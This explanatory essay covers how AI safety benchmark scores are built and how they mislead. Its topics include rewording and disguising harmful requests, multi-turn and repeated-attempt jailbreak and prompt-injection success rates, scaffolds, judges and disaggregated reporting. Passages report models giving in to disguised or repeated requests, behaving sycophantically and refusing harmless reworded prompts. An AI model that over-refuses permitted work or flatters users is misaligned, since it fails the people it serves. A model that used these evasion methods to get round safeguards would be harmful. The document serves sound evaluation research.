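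The distance might be the largest change to any one pixel. A limit like this makes attacks easy to define and compare, but it leaves out many changes that a person would hardly notice. Turning a photograph by a few degrees, for example, can change most of its pixels considerably. A classifier that withstands every attack within the limit may still fail on the tilted photograph.

To measure average robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, at five levels of severity each, to a standard set of photographs. They cover noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as pixelation. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the researchers divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier:

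Corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same five)

The mean corruption error is the plain average of the 15 results. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

| Classifier | Error on clean photographs | Mean corruption error | Brightness | Glass blur | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
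| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 68% | 98% | 102% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 69% | 91% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 57% | 89% | 77% |

VGG-19 is more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean photographs but less accurate on corrupted ones. It also does slightly worse than AlexNet on pixelated photographs, which can't be seen from its mean corruption error of 88.9%.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes a percentage point of error count for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would work. Any baseline would put the results on a common scale, but a different one could change which of two classifiers ranks higher if they have different weaknesses.

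The mean corruption error also falls when a classifier gets better at the original task. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a relative version, which first subtracts the error on clean photographs. This measure showed almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on both clean and corrupted photographs, but corruption reduced their accuracy by about as much as it had reduced AlexNet's.

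Robustness to one perturbation doesn't always carry over to another, so testers can't know whether it does without trying both. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it robust to other types. In their own tests, though, a defence designed against attacks also made a classifier much more stable under ordinary perturbations.

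According to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), two corruptions overlap if classifiers robust to one tend to be robust to the other. A benchmark with several overlapping corruptions gives too much weight to that kind of fault and may leave another uncovered. ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise make up a fifth of its average, and ResNet-50 scores between 80% and 83% on all three. The fragile-states indices similarly counted violence several times.

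### The same request in other words

The distance between two images has no obvious counterpart for sentences, because changing one word can reverse a request's meaning. Testers who reword a request therefore have to check that its meaning hasn't changed.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks in five forms each: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it to another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They wrote all the forms in advance and sent identical text to five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the five, judged whether each reply gave useful help with the harmful request. Its judgments agreed closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 replies.

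The table gives the percentage of requests that drew harmful help. The averages come from the published rates for each form.

| Model | Original wording | Average of five forms | Worst single form | At least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |
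| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |

No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and most of those showed a decrease in harmful help. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. A tester who looked at the averages could reasonably conclude that rewording hardly matters.

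The last column ranks the models differently because different requests failed in different forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help more often on the original wording than on any other form, and the other four forms lowered its average to 10.2%, but 27.8% of the requests got harmful help in at least one form. It ranks third of the five models on the original wording and on the average, and last on the share of requests that fail in at least one form.

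On average, testing with one randomly chosen form finds 53% of the failures found by using all five. The share ranges from 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two forms find 73% and three find 85%. These figures apply only to this set of forms. Three of the four rewordings rely on the same machine-translation tool, and nobody knows how well the five forms represent the ways people ask. A sixth form would probably find more failures and lower all these percentages.

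Giving the models five tries does not by itself seem to explain the extra failures. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times at temperature zero, the text of the replies often changed, but none of the 370 requests produced a new failure. Rewordings that changed the meaning also seem to explain few of the extra failures. Leaving out the forms that the judge thought had lost the original intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

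Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. For between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts, models answered the original but refused at least one reworded version. A test that uses only one wording of each prompt can therefore understate over-refusal as well as how often models help with harmful requests.

These were neutral rewordings, chosen without regard to whether they would work. Rewordings designed to make a model fail raise failure rates far more. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) restyled harmful requests from AILuminate to disguise their purpose, and the failure rate across 31 models rose from 3.84% to about 55%. The increase was 14 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 72.5 for Moonshot's. "Robust to rewording" could refer to either kind of test, and a model that does well on neutral paraphrases may do badly on disguised requests.

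### The same model in another setting

Developers often run a model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, divides up its work or checks its replies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change models' safety scores. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. The study collected 62,808 replies and analysed 60,112 of them, from six models on four benchmarks.

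Each model answered in four configurations. In the first, it received the question directly. In the second, it could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent configuration, another copy of the model criticised the first answer before the model gave a final one. The map-reduce configuration split the question into parts, had the model answer each separately, and combined the answers.

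Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, the share of safe replies was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with tools, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Based on these averages, the tool and critic scaffolds look harmless, while map-reduce looks harmful.

The sycophancy results are less simple. In this benchmark, a model must give an opinion after the user has revealed their own views, and it passes if it doesn't simply agree. The table shows the percentage of questions passed by each of the five models with usable data.

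| Model | Direct | With a critic | Map-reduce | Change from direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

Map-reduce raised the overall pass rate by 0.4 points, which is not a statistically significant change. But on the same questions, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A company that used the average to decide whether to put Opus 4.6 in this scaffold would get a much more sycophantic product than it expected.

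The average was also the less stable result. In an earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported average gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points for all three scaffolds. Gringras later removed the sycophancy replies attributed to Gemini 3 Pro after discovering that a different version of Gemini had produced them. The average gain from map-reduce fell to 0.4 points, while the changes for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 stayed the same.

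Part of the map-reduce effect arises because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras restored the options for a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the score they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 in the multiple-choice version (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus 4.6 led in the open-ended version (75.0% to 60.0%). A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones, so the reversal could reflect the marking as well as the models' behaviour.

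Gringras also estimated the reliability of a composite of the four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show whether the composite is nearly useless or quite good, which is reason enough not to approve or reject a model based on it. Gringras built the testing software with help from Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and recommends that others repeat the study with software built by a different model.

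### Single requests and conversations

Many benchmarks, including AILuminate, leave out another change of setting, from single requests to conversations. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, models' scores on the two had a rank correlation of 0.73. Models that did well on one usually did well on the other, with some large exceptions. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single requests to first on conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The benchmark sorts single requests by type of risk and conversations by how the risk develops, so the two sets probably differ in more than length.

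*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, describes two opposite ways models fail in conversations. Some answer harmless opening questions properly but don't adjust when the conversation becomes dangerous. Others become so cautious that they give little help to people with harmless aims.

Each turn in a conversation gives an attacker another chance, so higher failure rates in conversations don't by themselves show that conversation weakens safeguards. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one method may beat another only because it searches more extensively. Earlier conversation benchmarks also had limited coverage. According to *MultiBreak* (2026), they were either small extensions of single-request sets or machine-generated sets with little variety.

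*TurnWise* (2026) uses a cleaner design that pairs each conversation with a single prompt asking for the same thing. It finds that even strong models can do worse in the conversation, but it measures the quality of replies, not their safety. A safety test with the same design would show how much of the difference comes from the conversation and how much from the request.

### Attempt budgets

An attempt budget is the number of tries, or the cost, that a test allows before it records that a safeguard held. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

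1 − (1 − p)^k

A safeguard that stops 98% of attempts would probably fail at least once against someone willing to make 50. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

Real tries are rarely independent, and requests are rarely equally difficult. Suppose the average success rate is 2% because 2% of requests always work and the rest never do. Fifty tries at each request still succeed on only 2% of them. If 10% of requests work 20% of the time and the rest never do, the average is again 2%, but 50 tries succeed on 10% of requests. For any given average, differences between requests can only lower the result, so the formula gives an upper limit for simple repeated tries.

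*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in data that included 159 HarmBench prompts. Each prompt followed the formula, but success rates varied so widely between prompts that the average rose much more slowly with the number of tries.

Other departures from independence can raise or lower the result. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on the tenth try than on the first, and can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Repeating the same text to a model with the randomness turned off may achieve nothing, as Zhou and colleagues found. A company might also block an account after several suspicious requests.

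Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests show how far off the formula can be. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives those for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Measured success | Formula |
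|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for Opus 4.5 at ten tries but badly wrong at 100. It also fails to convert rates between different numbers of tries. Applied to GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 20.0% at 15 tries, it gives a single-try rate of 1.5%, half the measured rate.

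Rates with different budgets therefore can't be compared, even after a correction. With 15 tries against each model, GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker than Muse Spark. But Sol would seem about five times safer if its single-try attack success rate of 3.1% were compared with Muse Spark's 15-try rate of 16.5%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The 89% was based on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

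Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks beat simply repeating a request. An earlier study had put 160 unaltered requests to an older Llama 2 model once each and reported a 31% success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the same requests 50 times, with very random replies, and succeeded on 83%. The best special attack in the earlier study reached 88%, though with a different judge. Many of the requests were not really harmful, so these figures don't measure danger well, but they show that a large part of an attack's apparent power can come from the number of attempts it is allowed.

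Changing how many replies an attack may use can also reverse rankings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on an older open model. The first led by 32 points under its usual settings, when it could use up to 25 replies per request and the second could use only one. When both were limited to five, the first trailed by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the first attack organised its search, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

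Allowing more tries per request also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model once each, it gave no harmful replies by their strictest measure. When they sent each request 100 times, at an ordinary level of randomness, the model gave at least one apparently harmful reply to half of them. Some of that increase is probably real, because a model that refuses once may not refuse every time. But if a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe replies to the same request. A judge that is accurate enough for a single-try test may therefore be far too inaccurate when each request is sent 100 times.

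## How to break a score down, and what limits the breakdown

Testers could reveal many of the weaknesses that a composite score hides by disaggregating it, which means reporting results separately for each combination of user group, harm and perturbation. But each further division leaves fewer test items behind each figure, so the differences in a very detailed breakdown can be mostly due to chance.

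### A procedure for one deployment

Suppose a hospital wants to offer its patients a health assistant in English and Swahili. It could break down its safety test in five steps:

1. Choose the axes from the intended use.
2. Fix the cells, the minimum standards and the main comparisons before seeing any results.
3. Collect enough items for each cell on purpose.
4. Report each cell's pass rate with an interval.
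5. Summarise last, with weights that reflect expected use.

The hospital must cover two languages. Its main harms might be dangerous advice about medicines, failure to recognise an emergency, unsafe replies about self-harm, and refusal to answer harmless health questions. It could test each harm in three forms: a plain question, the same question with everyday spelling mistakes, and the same question late in a long conversation. Two languages, four harms and three forms make 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 cells. The hospital can leave out copyright, which hardly matters here.

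Fixing the cells beforehand stops anyone from searching the results for a division that makes the assistant look good or bad. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for problems worth testing later, and classifies most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

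A random sample of patients' questions would leave some cells almost empty. If a tenth of the questions are in Swahili and a twentieth concern emergencies, 4,800 random questions would include about 24 Swahili emergencies, or eight for each form. Giving every cell 200 items solves this, but the sample no longer resembles real use, so the hospital has to weight each cell by its real share of questions when it calculates the total. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights results by expected use, and can treat the weights as uncertain when nobody knows how people will use the system.

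Intervals matter most when a cell has to meet a standard. Suppose the hospital requires a true pass rate of at least 95% on emergencies. An assistant that passes 192 of 200 items has a measured rate of 96%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 98%, so its true rate may well be too low. With 197 passes, the interval runs from about 96% to 99%, and the hospital can be fairly confident that the assistant meets the standard.

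### How many items a cell needs

A public leaderboard has to serve many kinds of buyer, so it needs more cells. Four user groups, twelve harms and five perturbations make 240. The usual margin of error for a pass rate p measured on n independent items is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table applies this to a test with 4,800 items, spread evenly over the cells, and a pass rate of 90%.

| Result | How many results | Items behind each | Margin of error (points) |
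|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 4,800 | 0.8 |
| One user group | 4 | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| One perturbation | 5 | 960 | 1.9 |
| One harm | 12 | 400 | 2.9 |
| One harm for one group | 48 | 100 | 5.9 |
| One cell | 240 | 20 | 13.1 |

Estimating the pass rate in every cell to within three points would take about 384 items per cell, or 92,000 in all. Results for whole groups and whole harms need far fewer items, but they can miss a weakness that affects only one combination of group and harm. If a model passes 98% of items in every cell except one, where it passes 34%, the result for that harm falls by 3.2 points, which is easy to mistake for chance.

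The formula fails in small cells. For 18 passes out of 20, it gives a range of 77% to 103%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such error bars are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares many alternatives in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for pass rates based on 15 to 100 items. For 18 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, because they were overconfident nearly everywhere in tests of this size.

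All these margins assume that the items are independent, but test writers often produce many items from one template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on maths scores. The score's standard deviation over repeated draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

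The design effect estimates how much such sharing inflates the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. One way to fill 240 cells with less work would be to write 20 requests for each of the twelve harms, then adapt each request to every combination of four groups and five perturbations. This gives 4,800 items but only 240 original requests, each in 20 versions. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 6.7 and the margin on the total would rise from 0.8 to 2.2 points. The margin for a single cell would stay the same, since each cell holds only one version of each request for its harm. Comparisons between groups or perturbations would become more precise, because they would use the same requests.

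### False alarms

Comparing models in many cells also produces differences that aren't real. If two models were equally safe in all 240 cells, testing each cell with a 5% false-alarm rate would still yield about 12 differences.

Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) ran into this problem in *MemRiskBench*, which tests how agents misuse stored memories. They gave five small models 24 episodes for each of five risks. In the episodes that tested whether a model would leak one user's information to another, the weakest model passed 1 of 24 and the strongest passed 10. If the models were equally good, the probability of a gap that large would be only about 0.004. But they had made 50 such comparisons, and the Holm correction multiplies the smallest probability by the number of comparisons. The result was 0.22, above the usual limit of 0.05. If they had planned only ten comparisons, including this one, the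 corrected figure would have been about 0.04.

In safety testing, strict corrections make real weaknesses easier to miss. Missing one could kill a patient, which is worse than having the hospital run another round of tests after a false alarm. A sensible compromise is to retest every suspicious cell with new items before drawing a conclusion. Retesting 12 cells with 200 items each would take 2,400 items, compared with 48,000 for all 240 cells.

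Picking the best result by eye is worse. In Arawjo's example of eight prompt versions, each scored on 20 items, the highest-scoring version was not actually the best 43% of the time.

### Partial pooling and merging

Small cells become more informative if testers also use the results of related ones. Treating each cell separately gives noisy estimates, while treating them all as identical hides every difference. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes partial pooling as the way between these extremes. In its simplest form, the estimate for a cell is

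k × (the cell's own rate) + (1 − k) × (the average rate of related cells)

with k = V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true rates between cells and E is the variance due to chance in one cell. Suppose the average is 90% and true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 items, k is about 0.36, so a cell that measures 70% gets an estimate of 83%. With 200 items, k is about 0.85 and the estimate is 73%. The more evidence a cell has, the less the others affect it.

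Partial pooling usually lowers the average error, but it can hide the kind of cell a safety test is meant to find. In the same example, a cell that passed 7 of 20 items (35%) would get an estimated pass rate of 70%. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and retest any cell where the two differ greatly.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible method. It fits a regression that estimates performance for each combination of gender, age and ethnicity from the separate characteristics, plus terms for how they interact. A penalty keeps the interaction terms small unless the data support them. The test data covered 5,000 diabetes patients, but nearly half of the 32 combinations had fewer than 25 patients. Of the 620 women over 80, only six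 were Hispanic. The regression's estimates were considerably more accurate than those made separately for each combination, especially for the smallest groups.

The more common response to small groups is to leave them out or merge them into a category such as "other". Herlihy and colleagues criticise this because it can hide harm to people in those groups. Merging is reasonable when there is good reason to expect similar results, as with two kinds of spelling mistake, but it is a poor choice for languages that merely come from the same continent. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, fulfilled many more harmful requests in Yoruba than in Swahili, so a combined figure would be inaccurate for both.

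### When the mix of items reverses a ranking

Totals can also mislead when two models face different mixes of items, as in this invented example:

| | English items | English pass rate | Other items | Other pass rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 900 | 92% | 100 | 60% | 88.8% |
| Second model | 500 | 94% | 500 | 70% | 82.0% |

The second model scores higher than the first both in English and in the other languages, yet its total is 6.8 points lower. This is Simpson's paradox. It happens here because both models score lower in the other languages, which made up half of the second model's items and a tenth of the first's.

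Applying the same weights to both models fixes this. If 90% of users write in English, the first model scores 88.8% and the second 91.6%. If half do, the scores are 76% and 82%. The second model leads either way, but its lead within each language group could be due to chance.

Models on the same leaderboard can easily be scored on different mixes of test items. The scoring program may fail to read some replies, an adaptive test may give each model different items, or testers may add a language after testing the older models. A breakdown that includes each model's item counts shows these differences.

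### How judges distort a breakdown

A judge can create differences between cells, or hide them, by marking some kinds of reply more strictly than others. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to HarmBench's 400 requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark every reply under twelve different sets of instructions. All twelve defined harm the same way. Some asked the judge to assess each claim separately and others asked for one overall verdict, and half gave it the role of an expert.

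DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, while GPT-4.1's ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from small wording changes rather than larger differences in approach. Rankings also changed between versions. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% vs. 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% vs. 16.8%).

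The effect also depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Items | Gap between highest and lowest harmful rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 |

Copyright accounts for a quarter of the items, so a change of 39.6 points there moves the whole score by about ten points, which is most of the 12-point range in the six models' average. A total without copyright would probably have been much more stable. Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so the study shows how much the versions' verdicts differ but not which version is right.

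Different judges can also agree on the total score but disagree on nearly all of its parts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions, with and without documents from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of replies that each of three safety classifiers flagged as unsafe.

| Type of harm | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
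| All | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |

ShieldGemma probably misses help with fraud because none of its four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, is about fraud. A tester who used only this classifier would conclude that these models almost never give such help. The classifier's high rate for chemical weapons offsets its low rate for fraud in the total. Trends across models and conditions were broadly similar for all three judges, so the choice of judge matters less for comparing models than for deciding which harm a model handles worst.

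The same problem affects comparisons between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of requests in both English and Swahili, but the judge catches 90% of the harmful English replies and 60% of the Swahili ones. The measured rates are 9% and 6%, so the model looks safer in Swahili.

Testers can correct for this by having people mark a random sample of the replies. The simplest correction takes the judge's rate for all replies, adds the human rate on the sample, and subtracts the judge's rate on the sample. If a judge flags 10% of all replies, and people flag 15% of a sample where the judge flags 8%, the corrected rate is 17%. Arawjo uses a version that gives the judge's marks less weight when they are less informative.

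A judge's scores can still need the correction when its overall agreement with people is good. In an example that Arawjo constructed, a judge scored feedback written in two styles and rated the plainer style 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. The judge's agreement with human marks was 0.83, which most researchers would consider high, but it favoured longer texts, and the plainer style was shorter. After a correction based on 15 human-marked items in each style, the plainer style scored 1.43 points higher than the other.

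The sample has to cover each condition separately, since the judge's errors may differ between them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. At 30 marks each, the hospital's 24 cells need 720 marks, which a few bilingual nurses could manage. For 240 cells the total is 7,200, more than the 4,800 replies in the whole test. The operators of a large leaderboard could correct for the judge's errors in each language and each harm, but not in each cell.

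### What a difference between groups means

An accurately measured difference between groups may come from what each group asks. Suppose the hospital's assistant handles 98% of routine questions and 80% of emergencies safely in both languages. If emergencies make up 10% of the English questions and 40% of the Swahili ones, its pass rate is 96.2% in English and 90.8% in Swahili. The entire 5.4-point gap comes from the larger share of emergencies among the Swahili questions.

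*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for programs that predict outcomes, such as a patient's risk of illness. It shows that even the best possible predictor will generally be more accurate for some groups than for others when the groups' circumstances differ, so equal accuracy is an unreliable sign of fairness. In the hospital's case, equal pass rates could hide worse service in Swahili if the Swahili questions were easier.

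They propose comparing a group's result with the overall result, reweighted to match that group's mix of cases. If the hospital reweights its English results so that emergencies make up 40% of cases, the score falls to 90.8% and the gap disappears. When the researchers applied the method to American census data, differences in people's recorded circumstances explained more of the gaps between ethnic groups for predictions of income than for predictions of enrolment in public health insurance.

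Adjustment can't show whether the assistant does badly on emergencies because they are hard or because its developer neglected them. Choosing the right factors to adjust for also depends on assumptions about what causes the differences, and the data alone may not show whether those assumptions are correct. If the Swahili sample includes only patients who were comfortable using a chatbot, reweighting may not make it represent patients who weren't.

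The unadjusted gap still matters, because Swahili speakers would get unsafe replies more often. The adjusted comparison helps identify the remedy, which in this example is to handle emergencies better in both languages rather than to improve the model's Swahili.

Careful test design can avoid some of these difficulties. Barocas and colleagues describe a US government evaluation in which face recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. The difference may have arisen because the time between the two photographs varied by group. Testers can hold such factors constant, but doing so can hide other disparities. Poor lighting worsens face detection especially for people with darker skin, so a test conducted only in good light would miss that effect. Barocas and colleagues prefer to test every group under a range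 of conditions, which gives the clearest answer but multiplies the number of cells.

Translating the same questions into both languages would hold the content constant and show the hospital whether the language itself makes a difference. But it would leave out questions that only Swahili speakers tend to ask, so the hospital also needs some questions written by Swahili speakers.

### Whether shortened tests preserve the cells

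Detailed breakdowns require a lot of testing, so shortened tests are tempting, and they can estimate total scores very well. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 items to estimate models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000 items, with an average error under two points. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, so 100 items average fewer than two per subject, far too few to measure performance on any subject directly.

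*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no reduction that is safe for every test. A subset that preserves the overall ranking may still distort the gaps between models or reverse the order of two with close scores. Many methods choose items using older models' results, so they may miss a weakness that first appears in a new model. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), which proposes a way of removing similar items, warns that heavy pruning may drop the rare prompts that matter most for safety.

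Including every harm in the subset isn't enough either. When Jiang and colleagues randomly cut their 120 episodes to 24, keeping all five risks represented, the subset identified on average about a third of the high-risk models, defined as the two with the lowest overall pass rates. Their selection method identified both, but they had designed it using the same five models. When they left one model out of the design, the method chose 20 episodes about conflicting memories and one for each of the other four risks. One episode is far too few to estimate how often a model leaks private information.

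A better way to save money is to decide during the test where more items are needed. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes ending tests early on items where a model behaves consistently and concentrating on the most uncertain items and groups. The hospital could start with 50 items in each of its 24 cells, then use the remaining 3,600 in the cells whose scores are closest to their minimum standards. It would need a stopping rule designed for repeated checks, because if it stopped testing a cell as soon as an ordinary confidence interval cleared the standard, a lucky run of replies could let an unsafe assistant pass.

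## What an evaluation report should disclose

The hospital could publish its stopping rule and item counts so that readers can check that no cell passed because of a lucky early run. The testers also know most of the other choices that make a composite score misleading, and they could usually state each one in a line or two.

### A disclosure list

Each entry in this list deals with one way that a score can conceal a weakness.

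| What to disclose | What can stay hidden without it |
|---|---|
| The system tested: exact version, standing instructions, filters | A filter that accounts for much of the score |
| Coverage: user groups, languages, harms and perturbations tested, and the main ones left out | Untested cells, which have no effect on the total |
| Items per cell | Results based on a handful of replies |
| Weights and the reason for them | Judgements about whose harm counts for how much |
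| The result for each cell, with an interval | Weak cells that strong ones offset, and differences due to chance |
| The worst cell | A serious weakness in a long table |
| Over-refusal | A high score earned by refusing too much |
| Attempt budget | Safeguards that fail on the second or tenth try |
| The judge and its error rate | Harmful replies that the judge missed |
| How ranks change under other weights | A lead that depends on one debatable choice |
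| Item-level data: the cell, reply and mark for each item | Weaknesses that the testers' own grouping conceals |

If testers publish only one of these, item-level data is probably the best choice. Readers could then work out the item counts, the results by cell, the worst cell and the effect of other weights. But they couldn't tell how often the judge was wrong, or which gaps in coverage the testers knew about. Testers have to state those gaps. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found such a statement for only 34% of them.

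### The list filled in for Model B

Here is the list for Model B, which passes 98% of items in seven cells and 34% in the eighth. The other details are invented, including 100 items per cell and a separate set of harmless requests.

| Disclosure | Model B |
|---|---|
| System | Version of 1 November, through the developer's online service with its filter on. Not tested without the filter |
| Coverage | English and Swahili; fraud and self-harm; plain requests and requests disguised as fiction. Not tested: other languages, other harms, long conversations |
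| Items | 100 in each of eight cells, plus 200 harmless requests |
| Weights | One eighth per cell, because the testers had no data on real use |
| Results by cell | 98% (interval 93–99%) in seven cells, 34% (25–44%) in the eighth |
| Worst cell | Disguised requests about self-harm in Swahili |
| Over-refusal | 3 of 100 harmless requests in English, 9 of 100 in Swahili |
| Attempt budget | One try per item, with no follow-up |
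| Judge | A language model, checked against people on 30 replies per cell. In the worst cell, people marked 21 of the 30 as unsafe and the judge marked 20, so the corrected pass rate is about 31% |
| Other weights | Ties with Model A. Ranks above it if the worst cell has less than 12.5% of the weight, and below it if the cell has more |
| Item-level data | All 1,000 marks are public; researchers can request the replies |
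| Total | 90%, give or take 1.5 points |

These disclosures fit on one page. A bank whose customers all write in English could ignore the Swahili results and choose Model B, which scores 98% in English, compared with 90% for Model A. A Swahili crisis line would reject Model B, and might also reject Model A because it fails on a tenth of requests about self-harm.

### Separate results before a total

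The specimen puts the total last so that readers see the parts first. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) goes further and recommends judging each reply separately on several points, including whether it completed the task, complied with policy, posed a visible risk or refused. In a pilot with 54 replies, 46 complied with policy but only 36 fully completed the task, so a single pass rate would have depended on which of these counted as passing. Reynolds offers the test for diagnosing faults and rules out using it as a general safety score.

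A report should give the share of unsafe replies that a judge model missed, not just its overall agreement with people. When unsafe replies are rare, a judge that calls everything safe will still agree with people most of the time. In the pilot, a judge model's labels matched Reynolds's between 67% and 98% of the time, depending on the type of label, but its risk labels matched on none of the replies that Reynolds considered risky. These figures are rough, because the pilot had only 18 items and one human labeller.

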